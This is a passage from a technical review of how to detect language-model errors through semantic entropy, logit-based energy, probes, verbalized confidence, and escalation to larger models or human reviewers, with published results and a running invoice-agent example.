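Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on Meta's OPT models, which have 2.7 to 30 billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions. They used about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets. The model could read a passage containing the answer in CoQA, but had to answer from memory in TriviaQA. An answer counted as correct if it shared a long enough sequence of words with the reference answer. The team also checked the grouping of 300 generated answers by hand and found that the grouping model's decisions were right for 92.7% on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA.

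With the largest model and ten answers per question, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. It beat ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a separate answer, and a measure of how many words the answers shared. It also beat P(True), the probability that a model assigns to "true" when asked whether its own answer is correct. Counting the groups of answers with the same meaning had an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, the ten answers fell into 3.89 groups on average when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. The answers disagreed much less on CoQA, where the averages were 1.77 and 1.27.

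How well semantic entropy works also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and higher values give more varied text. On TriviaQA, a temperature of 0.5 worked best. Lower values produced too little variety, and higher values made the answers less accurate.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) reports a later, larger test on six models tuned for chat or instructions, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The team used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and simple arithmetic problems. They withheld the passages that accompany some of these datasets because the models made too few errors to study when given them. Each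 model answered in whole sentences, and GPT-3.5 judged whether answers entailed one another.

Over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average AUROCs were:

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with worked examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Ordinary entropy | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's embeddings | 0.687 |

The counting version of semantic entropy did about as well as the weighted one. The trained classifier got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. Semantic entropy doesn't need this training, which is an advantage for a company that can't predict what kinds of questions it will receive.

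Farquhar and colleagues restrict their claim to confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. The protein STARD10 transports fats, but when the researchers asked LLaMA 2 about its function, the model's answers included cell movement, the control of genetic recombination and the breakdown of fats. These answers differ so much that the entropy is high.

They don't class an error as a confabulation if the model repeats it because its training data contained a common misconception, because it reasons wrongly in the same way each time, or because training rewarded a misleading answer. Their test still counted these errors along with all other wrong answers. They therefore describe 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the score detects confabulations, and infer that confabulations made up a large share of the errors. But a manager who wants to see every wrong payment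 needs to catch the repeated errors too.

### Unanimous and wrong

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model is wrong when all of its sampled answers to a question have the same meaning, which makes semantic entropy 0. It tested Qwen3-8B from Alibaba and ERNIE-21B-A3B from Baidu.

| Model | Questions | Share of unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese SimpleQA | 44% |
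| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 25% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | Chinese SimpleQA | 23% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | TriviaQA | 14% |

Both datasets consist of hard factual questions, and most invoices are easier. But no threshold can catch these cases, since even an operator who escalates at the slightest disagreement would let all of them through.

Repeated errors can also lower the AUROC substantially. A unanimous wrong answer ties with every unanimous right answer and ranks below every right answer on which the samples disagreed. Suppose that 70% of a model's right answers are unanimous, and that each error that isn't unanimous ranks above a random right answer 90% of the time. Because the AUROC counts a tie as half, each unanimous error contributes only 0.35, compared with 0.9 for each of the others. If 30% of the errors are unanimous, the overall AUROC is about 0.74. If 70% are, it falls to about 0.52, even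 though semantic entropy detects the other errors equally well in both cases. Differences in the mix of errors could therefore explain much of the disagreement between published results.

TruthfulQA has a particularly unfavourable mix. Its 817 questions target common misconceptions, so a model has probably read the wrong answers many times. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers per question and found an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy. The average entropy was 0.115 for incorrect answers and 0.060 for correct ones. Both are very low, since the counting version would give 0.50 if just one of the five answers differed in meaning from the other four.

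They compared this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell right answers from wrong ones by a model's internal values. The probes reached 0.77 to 0.92 in that comparison. A breakdown by model, with the best layer chosen for each probe, shows a similar gap:

| Model | P(True) | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
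| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy did no better with the 7-billion-parameter models than with the tiny GPT-2, but the probes did considerably better. The larger models' internal values evidently separate true answers from popular false ones, even though their sampled answers don't.

However, the comparison gives the probes an advantage. Unlike semantic entropy, a probe needs labelled examples of right and wrong answers. The probes also classified answers supplied by the dataset, whereas semantic entropy measures variation in the model's own answers. Both limits of the probes matter for an agent, which has to check its own work.

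The probes also transferred poorly. After training on TruthfulQA alone, they averaged 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. Training on several datasets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models. A company could instead label some of its own cases. On TruthfulQA, a simple classifier using Qwen2-7B's internal values reached 0.78 with 25 labelled answers and 0.91 with 400.

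Probes may have an advantage only on misconceptions. On three datasets of ordinary questions, P(True) with Qwen2-7B scored between 0.93 and 0.95, about the same as a classifier using internal values. Cho and colleagues conclude that output-based methods do equally well on ordinary questions, but they made this comparison only with P(True), so it doesn't show that semantic entropy does equally well.

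### What instruction tuning changes

After its first training on text, a language model is called a base model and only continues the text it receives. Developers then tune it to follow instructions, usually with example conversations and comparisons between better and worse answers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Alignment Paradox* that this tuning makes models repeat their errors with much more confidence.

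They asked five pairs of base and tuned models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, 22,267 factual questions. They called an answer confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The base models gave confident wrong answers to between 0.2% and 0.5% of the questions, and the tuned models to between 2.5% and 9.3%. For example, tuned Qwen3-8B gave the capital of Saskatchewan as Saskatoon instead of Regina, with a mean probability of 0.987. Two annotators reviewed 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 493 were clearly false.

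The team also followed one Llama 3.1 model through its published training stages:

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After training on example conversations | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After training on preferred answers | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After training on automatically checked tasks | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

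Confident right answers also became much more common, so part of the increase in confident errors reflects a more confident model. But the last column shows that confidence also became less reliable.

Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to the way developers train on preferred answers. The usual method rewards a model for making the preferred answer more probable than the rejected one, and the reward keeps growing as the gap widens. Training can widen the gap even if the model lacks the relevant fact, which raises its confidence without teaching it the fact. They tested a version of this training with an upper limit on the gap. On confident answers, agreement between samples then separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.658, compared with 0.508 after the usual training. This supports their explanation, though 0.658 is still poor.

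They claim that the AUROC of semantic entropy falls from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on tuned ones, but they give no breakdown by model or dataset and don't say which answers they scored. The claim appears in a discussion of confident errors, and their detailed results for confident answers are very similar to the 0.51. On 500 right and 500 wrong confident answers from each model, agreement between ten samples had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B. If the 0.51 also refers to confident answers only, a low figure is unsurprising, because semantic entropy measures only disagreement between samples, and selecting answers with a probability of at least 0.95 removes most of the questions on which samples would disagree.

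Semantic entropy does much better on complete sets of questions. Ma and colleagues got 0.696 on TriviaQA with Qwen3-8B, one of the models in the later study, and 0.716 on Chinese SimpleQA. The six models in the *Nature* study were all tuned, and the averages for their three families were between 0.78 and 0.81. Tuning therefore doesn't generally make semantic entropy no better than guessing. It probably increases the share of errors that the score can't detect, and newer models with more extensive tuning may be affected more.

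Huang and colleagues report that 68.4% of Mistral-7B's confident errors at a temperature of 0.7 are "rigid", meaning that repeated sampling produces the same wrong answer. The figure for Qwen3-8B is 72.3%. The Mistral figure probably means that about seven samples in ten repeated the original error on average, not that all ten samples agreed in 68.4% of the cases. The average entropy of Mistral's ten samples was 0.782. If 68.4% of the errors had an entropy of 0, the others would have to average about 2.47, but the entropy of ten answers can't exceed 2.30 with the natural logarithms that the paper uses elsewhere.

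When sampled answers split 7/3 between two meanings, their semantic entropy is 0.61, so a low threshold would flag many of these errors. It would also flag many confident correct answers, because agreement differed little between the two groups.

Some of the paper's other numbers are inconsistent. The main results give Mistral's base model an accuracy of 52.3% over both datasets combined, but an appendix gives lower figures for each dataset, 28.5% and 45.1%. Tuning lowers Mistral's accuracy in the main results but raises it in the appendix. The large increase in confident errors appears in both sets of results, so it is more trustworthy than any exact ratio.

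### Using the numbers behind the probabilities

Ma and colleagues propose a remedy for unanimous errors. A language model first computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 and depend only on the differences between the logits. With two candidate tokens, logits of 20 and 15 give the first token a probability of 99.3%, and so do logits of 10 and 5.

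Ma and colleagues argue that the lost information matters, because earlier work on unfamiliar inputs found higher logits for inputs like the training data. A model might repeat the same answer to two questions with equal consistency but compute much higher logits for the one on which it had more training. Their score, semantic energy, is the negative of the logits, averaged over the tokens of each answer and then added up over the group of answers with the same meaning. With $n$ sampled answers, where answer $i$ has $T_i$ tokens and $z_{i,t}$ is the logit of its token $t$, the score for group $c$ is

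$$U_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in c}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} -z_{i,t}$$

Lower energy means less uncertainty. If the average logit is 20 in each of ten answers, the energy is −20 when all ten agree and −10 when only five belong to the group. The score therefore still depends on agreement, but it can also rank unanimous answers by their logits.

| Model and questions | Entropy, all questions | Energy, all questions | Entropy, unanimous answers | Energy, unanimous answers |
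|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.500 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.500 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.500 | 0.658 |

Energy improved every AUROC, but it still did poorly at separating correct unanimous answers from wrong ones. On Chinese SimpleQA, a threshold that accepted 95% of Qwen's correct unanimous answers also accepted 80% of the wrong ones.

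Ma and colleagues also acknowledge a theoretical weakness. Standard training doesn't fix the overall level of the logits, because adding the same number to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Logits reflect familiarity only as a side effect of how developers initialize and constrain a network, so the relationship could differ between models. An operator would need to test this relationship on each new model, which requires access to the logits.

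Huang and colleagues found another signal in the final probabilities. Even when a model gives its chosen token a probability above 0.95, the remaining probability can be concentrated on a few alternatives or spread over many. The entropy of this distribution separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.686 for Mistral-7B and 0.732 for Qwen3-8B. It outperformed agreement between samples for both models and required only one answer.

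### Obscure subjects and invented suppliers

A model can answer a trivia question wrongly even if the fact was in its training data, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the question was new to the model. Questions about events after the model's training, or about invented people and companies, would test novelty more directly. The studies above come closest with questions about obscure subjects, for which the relevant facts were at least rare in the training data.

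Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but little else about them online. They split the biographies into 150 factual claims instead of comparing whole biographies, because a model may mention a person's family in one sample and profession in the next without being unsure of either. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The semantic entropy of the new answers and the original claim predicted false claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. So semantic entropy can help detect false claims about obscure subjects, at least when the model's guesses vary.

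Huang and colleagues' results are less encouraging. About half of their questions came from PopQA, which asks about many little-known people and works, and the rest came from TriviaQA. The tuned models gave confident wrong answers about twice as often on PopQA as on TriviaQA (9.4% and 4.6% for Mistral-7B). The base Mistral-7B stayed below 0.4% on both. When the tuned Mistral was confidently wrong on PopQA, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 42 among its candidates, compared with 6 on TriviaQA. More sampling would therefore rarely produce the right answer, or even show that the model lacked it.

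The same mechanisms could apply if the purchasing agent had to give the tax number of a supplier that doesn't exist. If the model made up a different number in each of ten answers, the entropy would be 2.30 and the manager would see the case. If it gave the number of a real supplier with a similar name all ten times, the entropy would be 0 and the agent would proceed. The entropy would also be 0 if the model said all ten times that it couldn't find the number, so an operator would need a separate rule to escalate refusals.

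Semantic entropy is even less likely to catch the ordinary-looking invoice from an unknown supplier, because the agent would probably read the amount and account number correctly every time.

### Familiar questions with several answers

High entropy doesn't always mean that a model lacks knowledge. Suppose a colleague writes "order the usual paper" and the company regularly buys two sizes. The model knows both products well, but its ten answers may split 5/5, which gives an entropy of 0.69. If the model sometimes miscalculates a rebate and its answers split 8/2, the entropy is lower, at 0.50. A request to suggest a supplier of office chairs could produce ten different good names, which gives the maximum entropy of 2.30.

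Researchers call uncertainty that comes from the question or the world aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge epistemic. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't distinguish the two, and an operator can't tell from a semantic entropy score alone which kind caused it. Ma and colleagues argue that semantic entropy captures only the aleatoric kind. That seems too strong, since the answers about STARD10 varied because the model lacked the fact.

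The grouping step can also create disagreement where there is none. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 answered "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the program put them into separate groups and flagged a correct answer. The missing detail doesn't matter for a trivia question, but it would matter if a payment agent sometimes gave only the year of a due date.

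An operator can prevent some of these false alarms by specifying the form of the answer, for example an amount in euros with no explanation. That doesn't help with the request for "the usual paper", which lacks information. Escalating that request is still reasonable, but the colleague who wrote it is the one who can resolve it, and a manager who receives it as a possible model error may check the wrong thing.

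## Semantic entropy as a signal for passing a question to a larger model

Passing on a question helps only if the recipient answers it better. When the recipient is a larger language model, researchers can check this by running both models on every question. The same check with people would cost far more. Companies are interested because small models are cheap, and a good router (a program that chooses which model answers) would call the expensive model only when necessary.

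Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, used semantic entropy to route questions between a small model and a larger one. The small model answers each question ten times. If the answers differ too much in meaning, the router passes the question to the larger model. Otherwise, it returns the small model's most common answer.

### Three outcomes to predict

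The main test used 250 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems. The small model was Gemma 3 1B and the large one was Gemma 3 12B, which has about 12 times as many parameters. The published accuracies imply these counts:

| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 71 | 22 |
| Small model wrong | 50 | 107 |

The team scored entropy against three outcomes: the small model is wrong (157 questions), the small model is wrong and the large one is right (50 questions), and the large model is wrong (129 questions). Escalation helps only on the 50 questions in the second group.

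Semantic entropy is computed from the small model's answers, so it can predict that model's errors but contains no direct information about the large model. For example, the small model's answers may vary equally in meaning on two problems even though the large model can solve only one of them.

This limits how well even a perfect error detector could predict useful escalation. Suppose a score ranked all 157 errors above all 93 right answers but couldn't separate the 50 fixable errors from the 107 others. A fixable error would then rank above each of the 93 right answers and tie with each of the 107 unfixable errors. Since a tie counts as half, the AUROC would be

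$$\frac{93 + 0.5 \times 107}{200} \approx 0.73$$

If the larger model had solved all 157, the two outcomes would have been identical and the AUROC would have been 1.0. The limit therefore depends on both the larger model and the score.

### Results on GSM8K

These are the AUROCs, with 95% intervals in brackets. "Solution steps" is the number of calculation lines in the official solution.

| Score | Small model wrong | Small wrong, large right | Large model wrong |
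|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.871 (0.820–0.915) | 0.734 (0.668–0.799) | 0.639 (0.570–0.709) |
| Output perplexity | 0.647 (0.577–0.711) | 0.648 (0.562–0.731) | 0.490 (0.419–0.561) |
| Both combined | 0.852 (0.797–0.900) | 0.749 (0.685–0.813) | 0.608 (0.536–0.678) |
| Solution steps | 0.649 (0.584–0.712) | 0.522 (0.444–0.603) | 0.633 (0.564–0.702) |

On 150 other GSM8K problems, entropy predicted the small model's errors almost equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863 (0.790–0.926). Its AUROC for predicting useful escalation was only 0.648 (0.549–0.743), which makes the 0.734 less certain.

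The large model's accuracy of 48% is low for school problems. The team limited answers to 256 tokens, which may have cut off some solutions before they reached a result. The program took the last number in each answer as the result, so cut-off solutions would probably produce varying numbers and therefore high entropy. Some of the detected errors may be unfinished answers rather than wrong ones.

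The router's accuracy depended on how many questions it passed on:

| Share passed on | Router's accuracy | Same share passed on at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| 29% | 46.8% | 40.5% |
| 37% | 50.0% | 41.3% |
| 56% | 52.8% | 43.5% |
| 89% | 49.6% | 47.3% |

The large model alone scored 48.4%. The router beat it at several settings because it kept some of the small model's right answers to questions the large model got wrong. A perfect router would have reached 57.2%.

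The published rates imply that the router passed on about 141 questions at the best setting. The large model corrected 45 of the small model's errors, replaced 6 right answers with wrong ones, and repeated 13 right answers. Both models were wrong on the other 77, so more than half of the calls to the large model couldn't have helped. The router did pass on 45 of the 50 errors that the large model could fix.

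*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) also shows that the benefit of passing on questions depends on the larger model. When a model with 360 million parameters passed the questions it was uncertain about to a larger model of the same family, accuracy rose by 3 points on average. When it passed them to Phi-3.5-mini, a stronger model from Microsoft, accuracy rose by 26 points. These figures are rough, because most of the tests had only 20 to 50 questions. Some of the small models also scored far below chance, for example 8% on questions with two options, so part of the gain may come from the larger model putting answers in the right format.

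With Gemma 3 1B, Mudgal found almost no entropy on any dataset, even when the answers were wrong, and routing didn't help. Pishehvar and colleagues got 0.871 with the same model. The results probably differ because Mudgal's questions were yes-or-no or multiple-choice and the small models typically answered them at once, while the GSM8K answers contained worked solutions, in which each sample can go wrong at a different step. A company can't assume that a model whose answers vary between samples on rebate calculations will also vary when it approves or rejects an invoice.

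### A rule that reads only the length of the sum

Before using GSM8K, Pishehvar and colleagues tested the router on invented arithmetic problems, whose difficulty they controlled through the number of digits and operations. On 96 of these, entropy predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830 (0.742–0.904), and a second run on the same problems gave 0.867 (0.787–0.934). They considered this a success until they tried predicting errors by multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations. This rule scored 0.839 and 0.830 on the two runs, and a short text-matching pattern can apply it without running any model.

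These results are a tie, since entropy varied by 0.037 between two runs on identical problems. Longer sums cause more disagreement and more errors, so any measure that rises with the length of the sum will appear to detect errors. Running the small model ten times gave the router no better ranking than counting digits would have.

The team calls this comparison a difficulty baseline. To pass, a score must predict errors better than the difficulty of the question does. Entropy passed on GSM8K, where counting the steps in the official solution predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of only 0.649, even though this rule uses the solution, which a router would not have in practice. Entropy must therefore have separated problems that needed the same number of steps.

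Ranking questions by difficulty is too weak a control when the outcome is most common at medium difficulty. Useful escalation follows this pattern, because both models solve the easiest problems and fail on the hardest. The team therefore added a second control, which scores a question by how often the outcome occurred on other questions of similar difficulty. On GSM8K, this control scored only 0.558 for the small model's errors and 0.499 for useful escalation. The team recommends comparing any new score with whichever control does better.

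Tests of unfamiliarity need the same kind of control. Saghir's spam detector lost nearly all of its apparent ability to detect spam once the spam and ordinary messages had the same length. Similarly, if embedding distance flags most of the invoices that the purchasing company's agent gets wrong, but those invoices also have the most lines, a line count might flag them just as well. The company should compare each score with simple rules based on the length of a request, its language, or whether the supplier is on file. The supplier rule would also catch the ordinary-looking invoice from an unknown supplier, which none of the four scores is likely to flag.

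A difficulty rule may still be better than some commercial routers. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) found that no commercial router it tested beat a random choice between two models at the same cost. The routers' choices were at most weakly related to difficulty, and five settings tended to send cheaper models the questions with longer answers, which were usually the harder ones.

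The same team also trained a classifier on a small model's internal values to predict directly when escalation would be useful. On a test set of only 26 arithmetic problems, its AUROC was 0.895, compared with 0.733 for entropy. The difficulty baseline suggests that the classifier may have learned little more than the length of the sum, and the team reached 0.895 only after trying a series of changes.

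### Questions that neither model can answer

On PopQA's questions about little-known people and works, both models' scores were at first too low because the program graded only the last sentence of each answer. For example, it rejected an answer that named a politician's profession in the first sentence and his years in parliament in the second. After the team corrected this, the 12B model answered 28% of a small trial sample correctly and the 1B model 12%.

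Both models were wrong on the other 72%, and the small model never answered correctly when the large one was wrong. The team concluded that passing questions to the larger model was the wrong solution, because neither model had learned the facts. They stopped before measuring how well semantic entropy worked. A program that looks up documents would help more than a larger model.

This conclusion is slightly too strong. The trial rules out a router that is more accurate than the large model alone, because the small model gave no right answers that the large model would have missed. But the large model would still have corrected about 16 answers in every 100, and a router could save money by calling it only for those. The same applies to the arithmetic test, where a perfect router would have solved 65 of 96 problems and the large model alone 63. The team treats this small margin as a reason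 not to run such a test, but the router would have needed the large model for only 28 problems.

PopQA is more worrying for an operator who wants to detect unfamiliar requests, because passing its high-scoring questions about obscure subjects to a more expensive model would mostly have produced another wrong answer.

### What the samples cost

The router has to collect its samples before it can decide anything, including for questions that it then leaves with the small model. Let one run of the small model cost 1 and one run of the large model cost $\gamma$. With $k$ samples per question and a share $r$ of questions passed on, the router costs $k + r\gamma$ per question. Sending everything to the large model costs $\gamma$. The router is cheaper only if

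$$k + r\gamma < \gamma, \quad\text{which means}\quad \gamma > \frac{k}{1-r}$$

| Share passed on | Break-even $\gamma$, ten samples | Break-even $\gamma$, five samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1 | 5.6 |
| 30% | 14.3 | 7.1 |
| 56% | 22.7 | 11.4 |

Judging by parameter counts, $\gamma$ is about 12 for the two Gemma models. At the most accurate setting with ten samples, the router costs $10 + 0.56 \times 12 = 16.7$, or 39% more than calling the large model every time. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to cost, which also depends on the hardware and on how many answers it can generate at once.

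Halving the number of samples solved most of this problem. The team repeated the GSM8K test with three, five and ten samples:

| | 3 samples | 5 samples | 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, small model wrong | 0.791 | 0.865 | 0.862 |
| AUROC, small wrong and large right | 0.630 | 0.693 | 0.682 |
| Small model's accuracy | 31.2% | 36.4% | 39.2% |

Entropy detected errors as well with five samples as with ten, but noticeably worse with three. The small model's accuracy also fell with fewer samples, because its final answer is the most common one and a vote among three is less reliable. When the router used entropy from five samples and passed 55% of questions to the large model, it cost 11.6 and got 52.0% right. When it combined entropy with output perplexity and passed on 40%, it cost 9.8 and got 50.8% right. Both settings were cheaper and more accurate than the large model alone, which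 cost 12 and got 48.4% right. The team chose and tested these settings on the same 250 questions, so the gains would probably be somewhat smaller on new ones.

Another method compares single answers from several different small models and passes the question to a larger model when they disagree. Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025) tested this in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the larger one. Their system answered 84.3% of questions about a given passage correctly with 40% of the large model's computation, compared with 82.7% for the large model alone. On TriviaQA, it answered 75.0% correctly, compared with 80.7% for the large model and 77.6% for a router based on one small model's token probabilities. The small models disagreed so often on TriviaQA's short answers that disagreement was a poor guide to when to use the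 larger model.

### Looking up similar past questions

Pishehvar and colleagues also tried a method that avoids live sampling. They ran both models on a set of questions once and stored each question's embedding with the results. For a new question, the program finds the stored questions with the closest embeddings and takes a vote of their results, giving closer questions more weight. This requires computing one embedding instead of generating ten answers.

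The lookup predicted whether the large model would be right with an AUROC of 0.908 on the arithmetic problems, but 0.518 on GSM8K, which is about the same as guessing. The tests had only 60 and 100 questions, and the team had not kept the data needed to calculate confidence intervals, but the drop is much too large to be due to chance.

The team had expected this result on GSM8K. Before running the test, they checked whether a stored arithmetic problem's difficulty could be predicted from its neighbours, and found a rank correlation of 0.98. Arithmetic problems with similar embeddings were sums of similar length, so the lookup was in effect counting digits. The correlation was 0.23 on GSM8K, where difficulty depends on the steps of the solution, which are harder to tell from a problem's wording.

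The lookup scored 0.607 at predicting the small model's errors on GSM8K, compared with 0.872 for live sampling on the same questions. It uses far fewer units than live sampling, at 6.8 per question when 56% are passed on. Building the store of 150 questions took 3,300 units. The company would save that much after about 635 questions, compared with always calling the large model. Whether such a weak signal is worth using depends on how serious a missed error would be.

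Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, tested the method on tasks entirely new to the router. They used two large collections of datasets and removed one dataset at a time from the stored questions. Scores were accuracy minus a penalty for each model's price. On RouterBench, choosing a model based on the 100 nearest stored questions scored 0.6615, while always using the best single model scored 0.6618. On the other collection, this approach did slightly worse than the single model.

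The lookup fails here because every question has nearest neighbours, even if they are far away. On RouterBench, 78% of a new question's neighbours came from a single dataset, usually one with a similar topic or format, and that dataset was rarely the best guide to which model would do well. If the purchasing company's store contained only invoices, the lookup would handle a first request to change a supplier's bank details by relying on old invoices that mention bank details. The program should therefore also check how close the neighbours are and escalate when none is close, which means using embedding distance.

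Torti and colleagues raised the lookup's score on RouterBench to 0.7007 by replacing ordinary text embeddings with the internal values of Qwen2.5-7B at the last token of the question. Neighbours then more often had the same answer format as the new question, though this explains only part of the gain.

### When the recipient is a person

The cost of sampling hardly matters if the recipient is a person. Suppose one run of the small model costs a tenth of a cent and ten minutes of the manager's time costs €10. Then $\gamma$ is 10,000, far above any break-even value in the table, so the company needs to save her time.

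A person may also fix errors that a larger model can't. If the recipient were always right, every error of the small model would be worth passing on, so the relevant AUROC on GSM8K would be 0.871 instead of 0.734. Of the 141 questions that the router passed on at its best setting, 122 would have been worth passing on, instead of 45. On PopQA, someone with a search engine could correct many of the answers that both models got wrong.

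*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general version, in which the best rule passes on a question when the recipient's chance of being right exceeds the first model's by more than the cost of the call. Ranking questions by the first model's chance of being right is enough if the recipient is equally reliable on every question, but it can be badly wrong if the recipient is a specialist. For example, a manager may know the suppliers well but not foreign tax rules, so some of the agent's doubtful cases should go to an accountant instead.

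People also have limited time, so the right threshold depends on how many cases are already waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models this with experts who are always right but slow. In its main simulation, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. Without any waiting, every answer with less than a 75% chance of being right would be worth reviewing. With an expert who finishes a review in about one round in three, the paper's formula gives a threshold of at most 69%, which falls further as the queue grows.

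The model's chance of being right was estimated from how many of its 20 answers agreed. This worked well on GSM8K. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time when all 20 answers agreed, and when fewer agreed, its accuracy hardly varied with the number that did. Since 79% is above the threshold, the best policy would never send the unanimous answers to an expert, although about one in five is wrong.

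A system can also pass a question to a larger model before passing it to a person. In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) set a separate threshold and price for each step. Their system calls the larger model when the small model's answer is probably wrong, and a person when the estimated probability of error is too uncertain. Over 1,000 questions, the system cost less overall on three of four datasets than either model alone paired with a person. On the fourth, again medical exam questions, the gain was unclear, probably because the confidence estimates were poor.

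The assumption that a person is always right is the weakest part of these models, and handing people a decision can itself change how well they make it. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute breathing problems. Without AI, the clinicians missed 31% of the treatments patients needed. When a message told them that the AI was deferring to them on a diagnosis, they missed 42%, even though they had confirmed beforehand that the message gave no opinion either way. Some may still have read it as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition.

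In an earlier experiment on wildlife conservation, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), telling people that the AI had deferred, without showing them its prediction, made them more accurate. One difference is that the clinicians still saw the AI's predictions for the patient's other possible diagnoses, which may have drawn their attention away from the missing one. When an agent fills in most of an invoice and leaves one field for the manager, her situation is closer to the clinicians'. Her accuracy on invoices she handles from start to finish may therefore overstate how many errors she would catch in that field.

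## Asking models how sure they are

To get verbalized confidence, an operator adds a sentence to the prompt asking how likely the answer is to be correct, and the model writes a number or a phrase. This works even with closed models that hide their token probabilities. It doesn't require several answers to each question, as semantic entropy does, or access to the model's internal values, as probes do. The experiments below test whether the stated confidence predicts the correctness of the model's answer. They don't test whether it detects unusual text or requests that a manager would want to approve.

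### Before or after the answer, in numbers or words

Suppose the purchasing agent gets a certain kind of rebate right in six of eight attempts. If it has to state its confidence before calculating, the best it can do is say 75% every time, which doesn't distinguish the six right totals from the two wrong ones. Confidence stated afterwards can also reflect the calculation, so it could be high for the six and low for the two. But asking beforehand lets the company escalate the task before the agent has done any work.

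*Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared how many tokens three methods used on maths problems. A model trained to state its confidence first needed about 10 tokens to do so. A model trained to state it last needed 840, because it had to solve the problem first, and measuring agreement between several sampled answers took 9,549. The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.73 for confidence stated first, 0.85 for confidence stated last and 0.80 for agreement. On programming tasks, confidence stated first did best, with 0.74 compared with 0.67 for confidence stated last and 0.69 for agreement.

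The scale on which a model states its confidence matters less than when it does so. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to state its confidence in different formats. On maths, the AUROC was 0.74 with "low", "medium" and "high", 0.79 with whole numbers from 0 to 9, and 0.82 with probabilities. On general questions, it was 0.64, 0.67 and 0.69, but probabilities had a higher calibration error than the three words (0.33 against 0.24).

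Early findings were mixed. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that suitable prompts could produce calibrated confidence, and Tian and colleagues (2023) got meaningful figures by asking for them. Xiong and colleagues (2023) found that stated confidence was often too high, though less so in more capable models. Scale AI now uses stated confidence to report a calibration error for every model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. In April 2025, Han reported in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that those two models had significantly lower calibration errors than their predecessors.

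### ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of large commercial models. The first author wrote 200 multiple-choice questions by hand, each with four options, and the team keeps them private so that they can't end up in training data. There are 50 questions in each of four categories: spatial reasoning, exact calculation, recalling a particular word from a well-known book, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. One question in the last category asks for the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026.

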